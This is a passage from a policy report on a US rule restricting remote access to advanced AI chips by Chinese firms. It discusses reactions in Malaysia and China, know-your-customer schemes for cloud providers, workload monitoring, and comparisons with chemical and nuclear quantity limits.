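The rule's stated reason for choosing these five countries is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" of chips to China. Nanos and colleagues offer trade statistics as evidence. Chinese customs records show server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so Taiwanese servers that reach China through Malaysia count as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Units in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade average $350,000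 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

These statistics are suggestive, but they don't measure how many AI chips arrived, because the customs category also includes general-purpose servers. The same firm says its own data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At 145 kilowatts per GB200 rack, that could power about 10,300 racks, equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled through 2025. The later date explains some of the difference, and not all of the chips are GB200s, but SemiAnalysis clearly thinks smuggling is a larger problem than Epoch AI does. Section 744.24 does nothing about chips already in China.

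BIS also warned the countries that if their governments tolerate evasion, the United States may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or downgrade their status in the export control system.

### Responses in Washington and Beijing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. The rule came out a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal. Nvidia has since reinstated Jensen Huang.

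John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step against loopholes that China had exploited for years.

The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, disputes that Chinese companies had found a loophole, arguing that the data centres in Malaysia were mostly part of a system the American government had chosen for good reasons. BIS's advisory opinions support the claim that the government chose this system. But a government can withdraw permission it once gave, and BIS presents the control as "a logical extension" of the limits on sales to Chinese subsidiaries. Parekh's objection is more persuasive about past deals than future ones, because operators borrowed and built relying on BIS's advice.

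Two Chinese ministries protested on 17 November. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said that the rule went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed, and threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) published this statement in Chinese, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported it in English.

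"Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's law to dealings between parties in other countries, which describes this rule fairly well. A Malaysian operator and a Chinese tenant may now need American permission for a contract that no American company signs. Section 744.24 goes further than the older reexport controls because it restricts whom the chips' owner may serve.

### Malaysia

Malaysia has reacted most visibly of the host countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged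 re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements.

The Business Times article *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Malaysia was preparing an advisory for data centre operators at the time. In such an arrangement, one company provides the building, another runs the chips and a third uses them. BIS's list of responsible parties can cover more than one of these companies, so a landlord cannot safely assume that its tenant will handle the licence.

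Malaysia may also start collecting the information that the American rule depends on. Four days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

### Early effects on business

Investors reacted quickly to the rule. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company tied to data centres, fell by as much as 19 per cent during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A week later, Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) described investors and lenders reassessing projects that relied on Chinese demand. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of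 the year.

Nanos and colleagues collect reports of disruption further up the supply chain. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers, reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

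These figures are weak evidence of the effect of section 744.24 alone. The destination requirement could by itself explain the halt in server shipments, since it applies even to Malaysian operators with no Chinese tenants. Some of the damage also came before the rule. Three days before BIS released it, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Lenders were already worried about the smuggling investigations and possible new controls. Delayed contracts may also resume if BIS grants licences.

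According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese developers may respond by training models in China and running them overseas. The section applies equally to training and inference, so large inference sites would need licences too, but inference is easier to divide among sites below the threshold.

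## How providers would identify customers and add up their use

Section 744.24 can work only if providers know who their customers are and how much computing power each one uses. Any limit on rented computing power depends on these two facts and two more: who owns the customer and whether it also rents from other providers. A provider already measures use because it bills by the hour. It usually has a customer's name and payment method, but it often knows little about the people behind them and cannot see what the customer rents from competitors.

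The law requires banks to find out who their clients are. A similar know-your-customer (KYC) rule for computing power would require providers to identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, its owners. The United States proposed such a rule in January 2024, mainly to stop hackers.

### The January 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) applied to American companies that sell infrastructure as a service. Its identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. The 2023 executive order on AI added duties concerning foreign resellers and required reports on large training runs.

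Each provider would have collected every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would then have verified the identity of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 per cent of it. Providers could have chosen their own methods of verification, but would have had to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

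If a Shanghai company rents servers in Texas through a reseller in Singapore, the Texas provider's customer is the reseller. The proposal would therefore have barred American providers from supplying a foreign reseller that did not run its own identity checks. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct a problem would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

Providers would also have had 15 days to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department was to define such models separately, and the 2023 order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The report would have named the customer and its ultimate owner, estimated the number of operations, and given the dates, the main type of chip and how the finished weights would be protected. These duties would have covered German and Chinese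 customers alike, and would not have limited what anyone could rent.

The proposal would have missed most of the known chip rental in Southeast Asia. It covered American providers and their resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian operator that owns its chips and is neither. The Bureau also left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries.

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025, lists the proposal as not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reseller duties and training reports. The identity checks rest on the 2021 order, so the department could still finish them, but it is unclear whether it intends to. The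 November 2026 rule and the January 2026 licence conditions for China have introduced some separate customer checks.

### Checks that start at a threshold

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking only the largest customers. Their threshold is a total number of operations, set at first near the amount used to train GPT-4, which they expected only a handful of models to reach. A provider can estimate the total from its bills:

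operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,500 H100s running for 90 days.

Nobody knows a customer's final total at the start, so the provider would set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached 100 per cent without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because frontier developers use far more computing power than anyone else and already have to negotiate such large orders with a sales team.

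The checks would be more thorough than those in the 2024 proposal. Providers would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, the purpose of the rental and details of any subtenants. They would report customers that fit a government profile of high-risk customers, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can end a rental at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip. Being able to end a rental helps during training, but not after the customer has downloaded the finished model.

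The November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP measures capacity rather than accumulated use. It is also much lower, since a customer just below it would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Operators must therefore investigate many more customers than this scheme envisaged. These are still not casual customers, because 760 H100s, which roughly reach the threshold, cost about $13 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

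*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers could do with the information. As record keepers, they would store customers' identities and usage. As verifiers, they would compare a customer's statements with what its machines did. If a developer said it had trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider would check whether the usage fitted that claim. As enforcers, they would slow, suspend or refuse service. The 2024 proposal made providers mainly record keepers. It gave the government some power to block accounts over cyberattacks but none to stop a worrying training run.

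### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues used providers' privacy policies and interviews with six companies to work out which records already exist and how easily a customer could distort them.

| Record | What it can reveal | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, payments, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, with false details |
| Type and number of chips, hours used | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
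| Power use, traffic between servers | Which machines work together, and on what kind of task | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of processor cores and memory | How much computation took place | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code and training data | Exactly what the customer ran | Providers normally cannot inspect these |

The bill is the most reliable record, but it gives only an upper limit on the computing used to train any one model. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days gets 2.9 million chip-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The bill would be the same whether the customer trained a similar model, trained ten smaller ones or answered users' questions.

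Traffic and power use help providers tell a large training run from a service for the public. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady rate, with regular exchanges between servers and little traffic to the internet. A service for the public receives requests from outside, its groups of chips exchange less data with one another, and its load rises and falls with its users' day.

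Researchers have measured how well software can make such distinctions. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of AI model, using records from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the electricity drawn by a single Nvidia H200 in 930 five-second recordings. The method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was recognisable partly by the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters.

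Classifying jobs is harder on a cluster with many tenants than on one chip in a laboratory, where researchers usually run the jobs themselves, with similar software and few kinds of hardware. Even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when reportable runs are rare. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are reportable training runs, and gets 5 per cent of each kind wrong. It would flag 9 or 10 of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs. A provider can remove random errors by measuring a run many times over several months, but this would not remove a mistake that recurs every time.

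Customers might also disguise their work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), researchers disguised 59 of their 93 training jobs as inference or non-AI work. They trained a classifier on more than 100 hours of chip measurements, using only measurements that do not slow the chip. An earlier method, WAVE, identified inference jobs with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but collecting its data made the jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

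*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classifying workloads depends on training and inference leaving different traces, and that these traces may become more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes training and inference. This matters less for section 744.24, because its threshold covers both. The exemption for recommender systems is harder to police, since an operator would have to tell one kind of AI model from another, rather than training from inference.

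A customer could instead prove what it ran. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. With suitable software, this area could produce a signed statement that a job used a certain amount of computation or a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues consider this promising but not yet proven in commercial use. The same feature makes it harder for a provider to inspect the job directly.

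### One customer at three providers

Suppose a Shanghai company wants to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It rents H100s for 90 days from three providers: one in Osaka under its own name, one in Johor through a Singapore subsidiary, and one in Texas through a reseller. The chips run at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Provider | H100s | Chip-hours | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
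|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 15,000 | 32.4 million | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 46% |
| Johor | 12,000 | 25.9 million | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 37% |
| Texas | 10,000 | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 31% |
| Total | 37,000 | 79.9 million | 11.4 × 10²⁵ | 114% |

No provider's figure reaches even the 50 per cent warning level. The company could link the three sites and exchange results occasionally, with some loss of efficiency. It could also train at each site in turn, moving the unfinished model from one to the next, which would take 270 days.

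Only the company knows its total use. The provider in Osaka has the company's real name, the one in Johor has the subsidiary's, and the one in Texas has the reseller's. If all three reported to one government office, officials would see three apparently unrelated customers until they traced the common parent. The Osaka and Johor rentals are large enough to need licences under section 744.24, so American officials could add those two together from the applications, but they would still be missing the Texas rental.

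Heim and colleagues suggest that providers look at the rate of use as well as the total. The company's 15,000 H100s at Osaka would alone reach 10²⁶ operations in about 195 days if they kept running. A rule that flagged anyone able to reach the threshold within a year would catch all three rentals on the first day. But the rule would miss any rental below about 8,000 H100s, so the company could get the same total by renting 7,400 from each of five providers.

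Providers could also compare their customer lists. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest. The three providers in this example would find a match only if they listed each customer's ultimate parent, and they would still have to add up the hours. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. Officials have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns, and Egan and Heim wanted similar guidance for computing power. The 2024 proposal encouraged providers to join a data-sharing consortium, but the consortium's purpose was to detect cyberattacks.

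Each provider could report its customers' parent companies and chip-hours to a government register, where an official would add up each parent's total. Alternatively, a tenant could sign a statement listing everything it rents, much as the Diffusion Rule made buyers certify what they had received from all suppliers. If the tenant lied and officials later found the other contracts, they would have a clear offence to prosecute. Banking law has a similar offence. After American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their payments to avoid the reports, and Congress made that a crime in itself.

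### Checking the provider

Providers earn money from the customers they would have to report. Heim and colleagues see the greatest risk where the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, because both gain from hiding a large run. Banks neglected similar reporting duties for more than a decade, and their reports increased sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

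If officials know how many chips a provider owns, they can check the use it reports. A provider with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours to sell in 90 days. If it reports 30 million as used by customers and 2 million as idle, 11.2 million are unaccounted for, equal to about 5,200 chips running full-time. A registry of chip sales and transfers, which Heim and colleagues favour, would give officials the chip count.

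Newer proposals would rely less on providers' own reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests putting meters inside chips to count clock cycles or similar activity, with security features to confirm which hardware a report came from. This would require changes to future chips. Gargiulo proposes measuring electrical power from outside the chip, because an operator can falsify the chip's own readings. Inspectors would need a probe on the power supply, and scaling the method from one chip to a whole data centre is a separate problem.

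### Privacy

A company that rents computing power from a provider may not want a foreign government to know how much it uses, let alone for what purpose. Detailed measurements could also expose trade secrets. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, so American reporting rules could put a provider in breach of European law. Customers might move to providers elsewhere.

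The usual reply is that providers can add up chip-hours without reading code or data, and that they already hold these figures for billing. Heim and colleagues would also have providers report customers only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and would let them report customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments. These points answer much of the concern about a scheme limited to very large customers, but not the concern about the identity checks in the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer, including someone renting a single small server. Reporting only on suspicion would also miss customers that split their use among providers, because no single provider would have reason to suspect them.

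### Costs for small providers and resellers

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because officials did not know how many companies the proposal would affect. The low estimate is based on 25 providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not sell computing power. The high estimate works out to about $93,000 per company, which would be trivial for Amazon but a serious expense for a small reseller.

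Checking one new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Much of the rest of the high estimate comes from revising the programme up to three times a year. The estimates leave out foreign resellers' own costs, and the Bureau could not say how many such resellers exist.

It refused to exempt small providers because hackers could simply move to them. Instead, American resellers could adopt their supplier's programme, and providers with good defences against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, though not from the training reports. The refusal makes sense for cyberattacks, which may need only one server. For AI, exempting small customers would remove most of the work without losing much information. Exempting small providers would still be a mistake, because a fairly small company can run the 95 ordinary servers needed to hold 760 H100s.

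### Shell companies

Some comments the Bureau received in 2021 predicted that identity checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to get past them. A well-funded company can register a new firm, appoint a local director and rent chips in the new firm's name. Owners can also avoid the 25 per cent ownership threshold. If five partners each hold 20 per cent, none reaches it, and the provider has to decide whether any of them has "substantial control", a term the Bureau asked the public to help define.

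Egan and Heim expected a US rule, due to start in January 2024, to help by requiring companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned them. But in March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also argued that so few customers rent at this scale that officials can investigate them one by one, and this argument has held up better. Heim and colleagues likewise recommend the checks that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

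A customer's source of money is also harder to disguise than its name. At $2 per chip-hour, the Texas rental in the example costs about $43 million for 90 days. A new firm without products or staff would have to explain where the money came from if someone asked.

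## Whether a control list can express a limit on a total

A control list can express a limit on a total. Governments have limited total quantities of chemicals and nuclear materials for decades, and one international nuclear list includes yearly quantities in its entries. But the chemical and nuclear limits also depend on records that plants and governments keep and international inspectors check. No such records exist for chips, and they would have to show who uses each chip as well as where it is.

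### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 mostly covers ingredients that industry uses in moderate amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that factories make in bulk, such as phosgene.

Only Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a ceiling on the total amount a country may hold. Under the *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time and acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year. A country that starts the year with 700 kilograms can acquire 300 more. If it then uses 500 kilograms in research, it can acquire another 500. It would still have 200 kilograms of its yearly allowance left, but it couldn't acquire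 any more until it used some of its stock.

A country that makes these chemicals must make most of them at a single small facility. Each year the country declares how much the facility produced, used and received, and the most it stored at any time. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the facility, mainly to check that the total stays within 1 tonne.

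Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare anything. It would take 10,000 of them to make a tonne. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small chip orders was far larger relative to its ceiling, since about 30 yearly allowances equalled a country's allocation for licensed buyers.

For the other two schedules, quantities trigger duties but do not limit what a plant may make. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires a country to declare a site if one of its plants handled more than a threshold amount in any of the previous three calendar years, or is expected to in the next one. A plant therefore cannot avoid declaration by cutting its output for a year. The threshold is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, and inspections start at ten times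 those amounts. For Schedule 3, the thresholds are 30 tonnes a year for declaration and 200 tonnes a year for inspection.

National governments first add up the figures for their own countries. In Britain, a national authority compiles the yearly declarations, sends them to the OPCW and helps its inspectors, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. Countries also declare their imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals by trading partner, so the sending and receiving countries should both count each shipment. Their figures do not always match. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), this was partly because countries had no agreed understanding of "import" and "export". In 2008 they agreed that, for these declarations, an import is the physical movement of a chemical into a country.

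### Nuclear materials

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 member governments in 2016, keeps a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that its members should export only under certain conditions. Some entries apply only above a total quantity. The group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016) lists heavy water, which some reactors need, only when exports to one country exceed 200 kilograms of deuterium atoms (about 1 tonne of heavy water) in a calendar year. Natural uranium has a similar exemption below 500 kilograms.

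Suppose a supplier country sends heavy water containing 150 kilograms of deuterium to a customer in March, and another 100 kilograms to a different customer in the same country in October. Neither shipment would be on the list by itself, but together they exceed the limit. Whether the list covers the October shipment therefore depends on what the supplier sent in March, while earlier shipments make no difference under the chip entry.

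The guidelines apply the limit to each supplier separately. Twenty governments could each send one country just under 500 kilograms of natural uranium, almost 10 tonnes in all, without any of them reaching its limit. Instead of keeping a shared tally, the suppliers depend on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). With narrow exceptions, they should export listed items to a country without nuclear weapons only if it has accepted IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections that covers all its nuclear material.

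The standard agreement appears in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The country keeps accounts for each plant or other defined area and reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month. It also measures what is actually there and compares the result with its books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

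IAEA inspectors examine the records and take their own measurements, and the agency keeps one inventory for the whole country.

Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A country may lawfully hold much more, because these amounts are detection goals and not limits on its total stock. The US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, according to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025).

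The IAEA's additional protocol with Liberia also covers split orders. Liberia must report uranium exports to the same country for non-nuclear purposes once they total more than 10 tonnes in a year, even if each shipment is smaller.

| Rules | Quantity | Who declares | Who adds up | Period | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Ceiling of 1 tonne per country | Government | Government, then OPCW | At any time, and each year | OPCW |
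| Schedule 2 chemicals | Declaration above 1 kg to 1 tonne per plant | Government, using companies' figures | Government, then OPCW | Calendar year | OPCW |
| Nuclear suppliers' list | Exemption below 500 kg of natural uranium per recipient country | Exporter, to its own government | Each supplier government | Calendar year | IAEA, under separate agreements |
| Nuclear safeguards | Goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium | Government | Government and IAEA | Monthly reports and regular stocktaking | IAEA |

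### What a total needs

An exporter needs only a product and its datasheet to apply an ordinary list entry. A limit on a total also needs a unit of measurement, a rule for what is counted together, a time period, someone responsible for the total, and someone able to add up the figures and check them.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a usable unit for chips. Like the IAEA's unit for uranium, it reflects quality as well as quantity. The IAEA multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment, so a tonne enriched to 5 per cent counts as 2.5 "effective kilograms" and a tonne enriched to 20 per cent counts as 40. TPP gives a new chip more weight than an old one. But it is a less stable measure, because each generation of chips changes how much useful work a given TPP can do. The physics of uranium has not changed, and the IAEA still uses its formula from 1972.

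The boundary is harder to draw for chips than for chemicals. Someone has to have a chemical on site to use it, so a definition based on physical movement works well, but chips can be used remotely. Suppose a data centre in Johor holds 20,000 H100s and a Shanghai company rents 15,000 of them. Officials would count 20,000 chips towards a ceiling for Malaysia and 15,000 towards a ceiling for Chinese companies. If they added the two totals, they would count 15,000 chips twice. They have to decide whether to count a chip by its location, its owner or its user, or keep a separate total for each.

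The right period also depends on what officials want to limit. Chemicals get used up, but a chip is still there after a year of use, so a yearly limit on deliveries needs to be paired with a limit on stock, as in Schedule 1. For rentals, officials also have to choose whether to limit chip-hours or capacity. A customer that rents 12,000 H100s for a month uses as many chip-hours as one that rents 1,000 for a year, but has 12 times the capacity while the rental lasts.

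Under the chemical and nuclear agreements, a government is responsible for the national total and passes duties on to its plants. A rented chip may have its owner, operator and tenant in three different countries. Section 744.24 puts the duty on the companies that supply or transfer the chips, although only the tenant's parent company knows its total use.

An accountant would find the chips themselves easy to count. The IAEA distinguishes bulk material, such as powder, from items that people can identify one by one, and chips are items. Suppose inspectors at a site with 100,000 H100s want to detect the loss of 760, or about 12 million TPP, and check 400 serial numbers at random. With 0.76 per cent of the chips missing, the chance of finding all 400 in place is

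0.9924⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

They would therefore have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that something was wrong.

Stocktaking would not reveal a forbidden rental, however, because a chip that a restricted company has used for three months is still in its rack, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the next inventory. Officials would also need frequent records of use, because a cloud provider can change tenants within minutes. By contrast, the IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into bomb components takes 3 to 12 months, which gives inspectors time to notice a loss.

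### Whether a fixed number stays meaningful

Even an accurate total is useful only if it is related to the danger. Researchers have debated this relationship mainly in the context of laws covering AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker called the relationship between computing power and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and predicted that hard-coded thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

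Later work supports parts of Hooker's argument. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Developers can also spend more computation when a model answers questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as capable as models above it. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028.

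Supporters reply that a compute threshold is only a first filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer examination. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call them one tool among many and want more research on how to update them and combine them with tests of what models can do.

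This dispute applies only partly to export controls. A limit on the hardware a company can use covers both training a model and running it, so using extra computation to answer queries is less of a loophole. Hooker's point about rapid change still applies. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, in two years a company with 12 million TPP could do what takes 108 million today. Thresholds for single chips become outdated in the same way, so rapid change doesn't favor them over totals, but it is a reason to put the number where officials can change it quickly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, can amend its guidelines only by unanimous consent.

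### Items alone, totals beside the list, or registration

The main argument for keeping totals out of lists is enforcement. A customs officer can compare the part number on a crate with a list, but can't tell how many chips the buyer already has or who will log in to them. The European Union's dual-use regulation (2021) aligns its terms with customs law as far as possible, because customs authorities have an important role in enforcing it. An item entry also lets the exporter check before the sale whether a product is controlled. The nuclear suppliers' list is a partial counterexample because it applies a total to heavy water, but far fewer companies export heavy water than servers. The main drawback of an items-only list is that it doesn't control the pooling of chips or the rental of computing power.

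The United States sets limits on totals outside the control list, in licence conditions such as the January 2026 cap on sales to China and in end-use rules such as section 744.24. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure, with schedules that name the chemicals and a separate annex that sets the quantities. This arrangement leaves customs officers with a simple list and lets officials change a total without redefining the chip. It also suits the use of a threshold as a first filter, because a data centre that exceeds 12 million TPP faces case-by-case review rather than automatic refusal. However, nobody adds up the computing power that one customer rents from unrelated operators.

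Registering the hardware could fill that gap. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, and whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC holding about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. The paper suggests an international registry in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of an AI chip, while cloud providers would report their largest users. Few factories could make unregistered "ghost chips". The treaty draft with the 16-H100 threshold would go much further and monitor even small clusters.

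Sastry and colleagues also describe serious drawbacks. The reported data would attract spies, and oppressive governments could misuse a registry. Inspectors who find a data centre still don't know what its customers are running. Registration also could not fully replace a list, because officials would have to define which chips to register. The chemical and nuclear inspection systems likewise start from a list of substances.

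The simplest limit on a total would be a yearly cap on how many AI chips the world's factories may produce. Sastry and colleagues expect such a cap to raise prices, discourage investment in new factories, and give governments no say in who gets the chips. They also consider a public reserve that would buy most advanced chips and then resell them or rent them out. This would give governments that say, but might give the reserve too much power.

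Limits on total computing power, set alongside the control list, are the most workable of these arrangements for now because they can start without a new institution. To enforce them reliably, officials would still need the kind of data that a registry and cloud reports could provide.

### How other countries treat cloud access

The international lists are of little use for controlling rented chips. The Wassenaar lists, which include the older computer entries, cover goods, software and technology, but not computing services. Members have had to decide for themselves how to treat the cloud, and they have mostly dealt with software and technical data on a server rather than the use of its chips.

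The European Union controls electronic transmissions of dual-use software and technology to places outside its customs territory. To reduce paperwork, its regulation suggests general licences or common interpretations for transmissions to a cloud. More than three years later, in *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU was still asking the European Commission to explain what counts as an export in the cloud and who the exporter is. It warned that without an answer, member states could interpret the regulation differently.

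British controls cover overseas access to controlled technology, according to the UK government's *Export of technology remote access and the use of cloud computing services* (2021). An engineer in Shanghai opening a controlled design file on a server in London can therefore be a transfer. But DIGITALEUROPE (2021), an industry association, reports that British guidance, like the American advisory opinions, does not treat running a program on the provider's server without downloading it as an export of the software.

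In 2013, Japan expanded its definition of providing technology, mainly to cover services that let customers use a program without downloading it, as the Japanese export-control body CISTEC explains. A circular from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry requires licences for certain deals that provide listed technology, including programs, to people abroad.

None of this clearly covers a Shanghai company that rents bare H100s in Osaka and uploads its own code, because the operator gives the company no controlled software or technology. If the operator also supplied a listed program, Japan's definition could apply, but the licence would be for the program, regardless of how many chips ran it.

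### When only one country counts

The Osaka operator may still need an American licence for a rental that Japan does not restrict. But jurisdiction over the chips does not give the United States a full record of who uses them.

A limit on total computing power also lacks a second record to check declarations against. When two countries declare the same chemical shipment, a mismatch between their figures can reveal a false one. But if an operator understates how much computing power its Chinese customers use, no Japanese declaration will contradict it. Malaysia's proposed law on monitoring data centres could provide such a check there, if Malaysia shared the results.

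An American limit on total computing power also leaves out chips that Chinese companies make themselves, which by ChinaTalk's estimate supply nearly a third of their computing power. China has not agreed to the limit, so it has little reason to help anyone verify it. By contrast, countries accepted the 1-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals by joining a treaty that also binds the United States.

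Countries that supply chips or host data centres could agree on a common threshold without China's consent. If Japan, Malaysia and the United States each recorded the parent company behind every large rental and shared their records, they could add up a customer's use across all three countries. Nuclear suppliers also agreed on their list without waiting for every recipient to join, but they could rely on IAEA inspectors to check what the recipients held.
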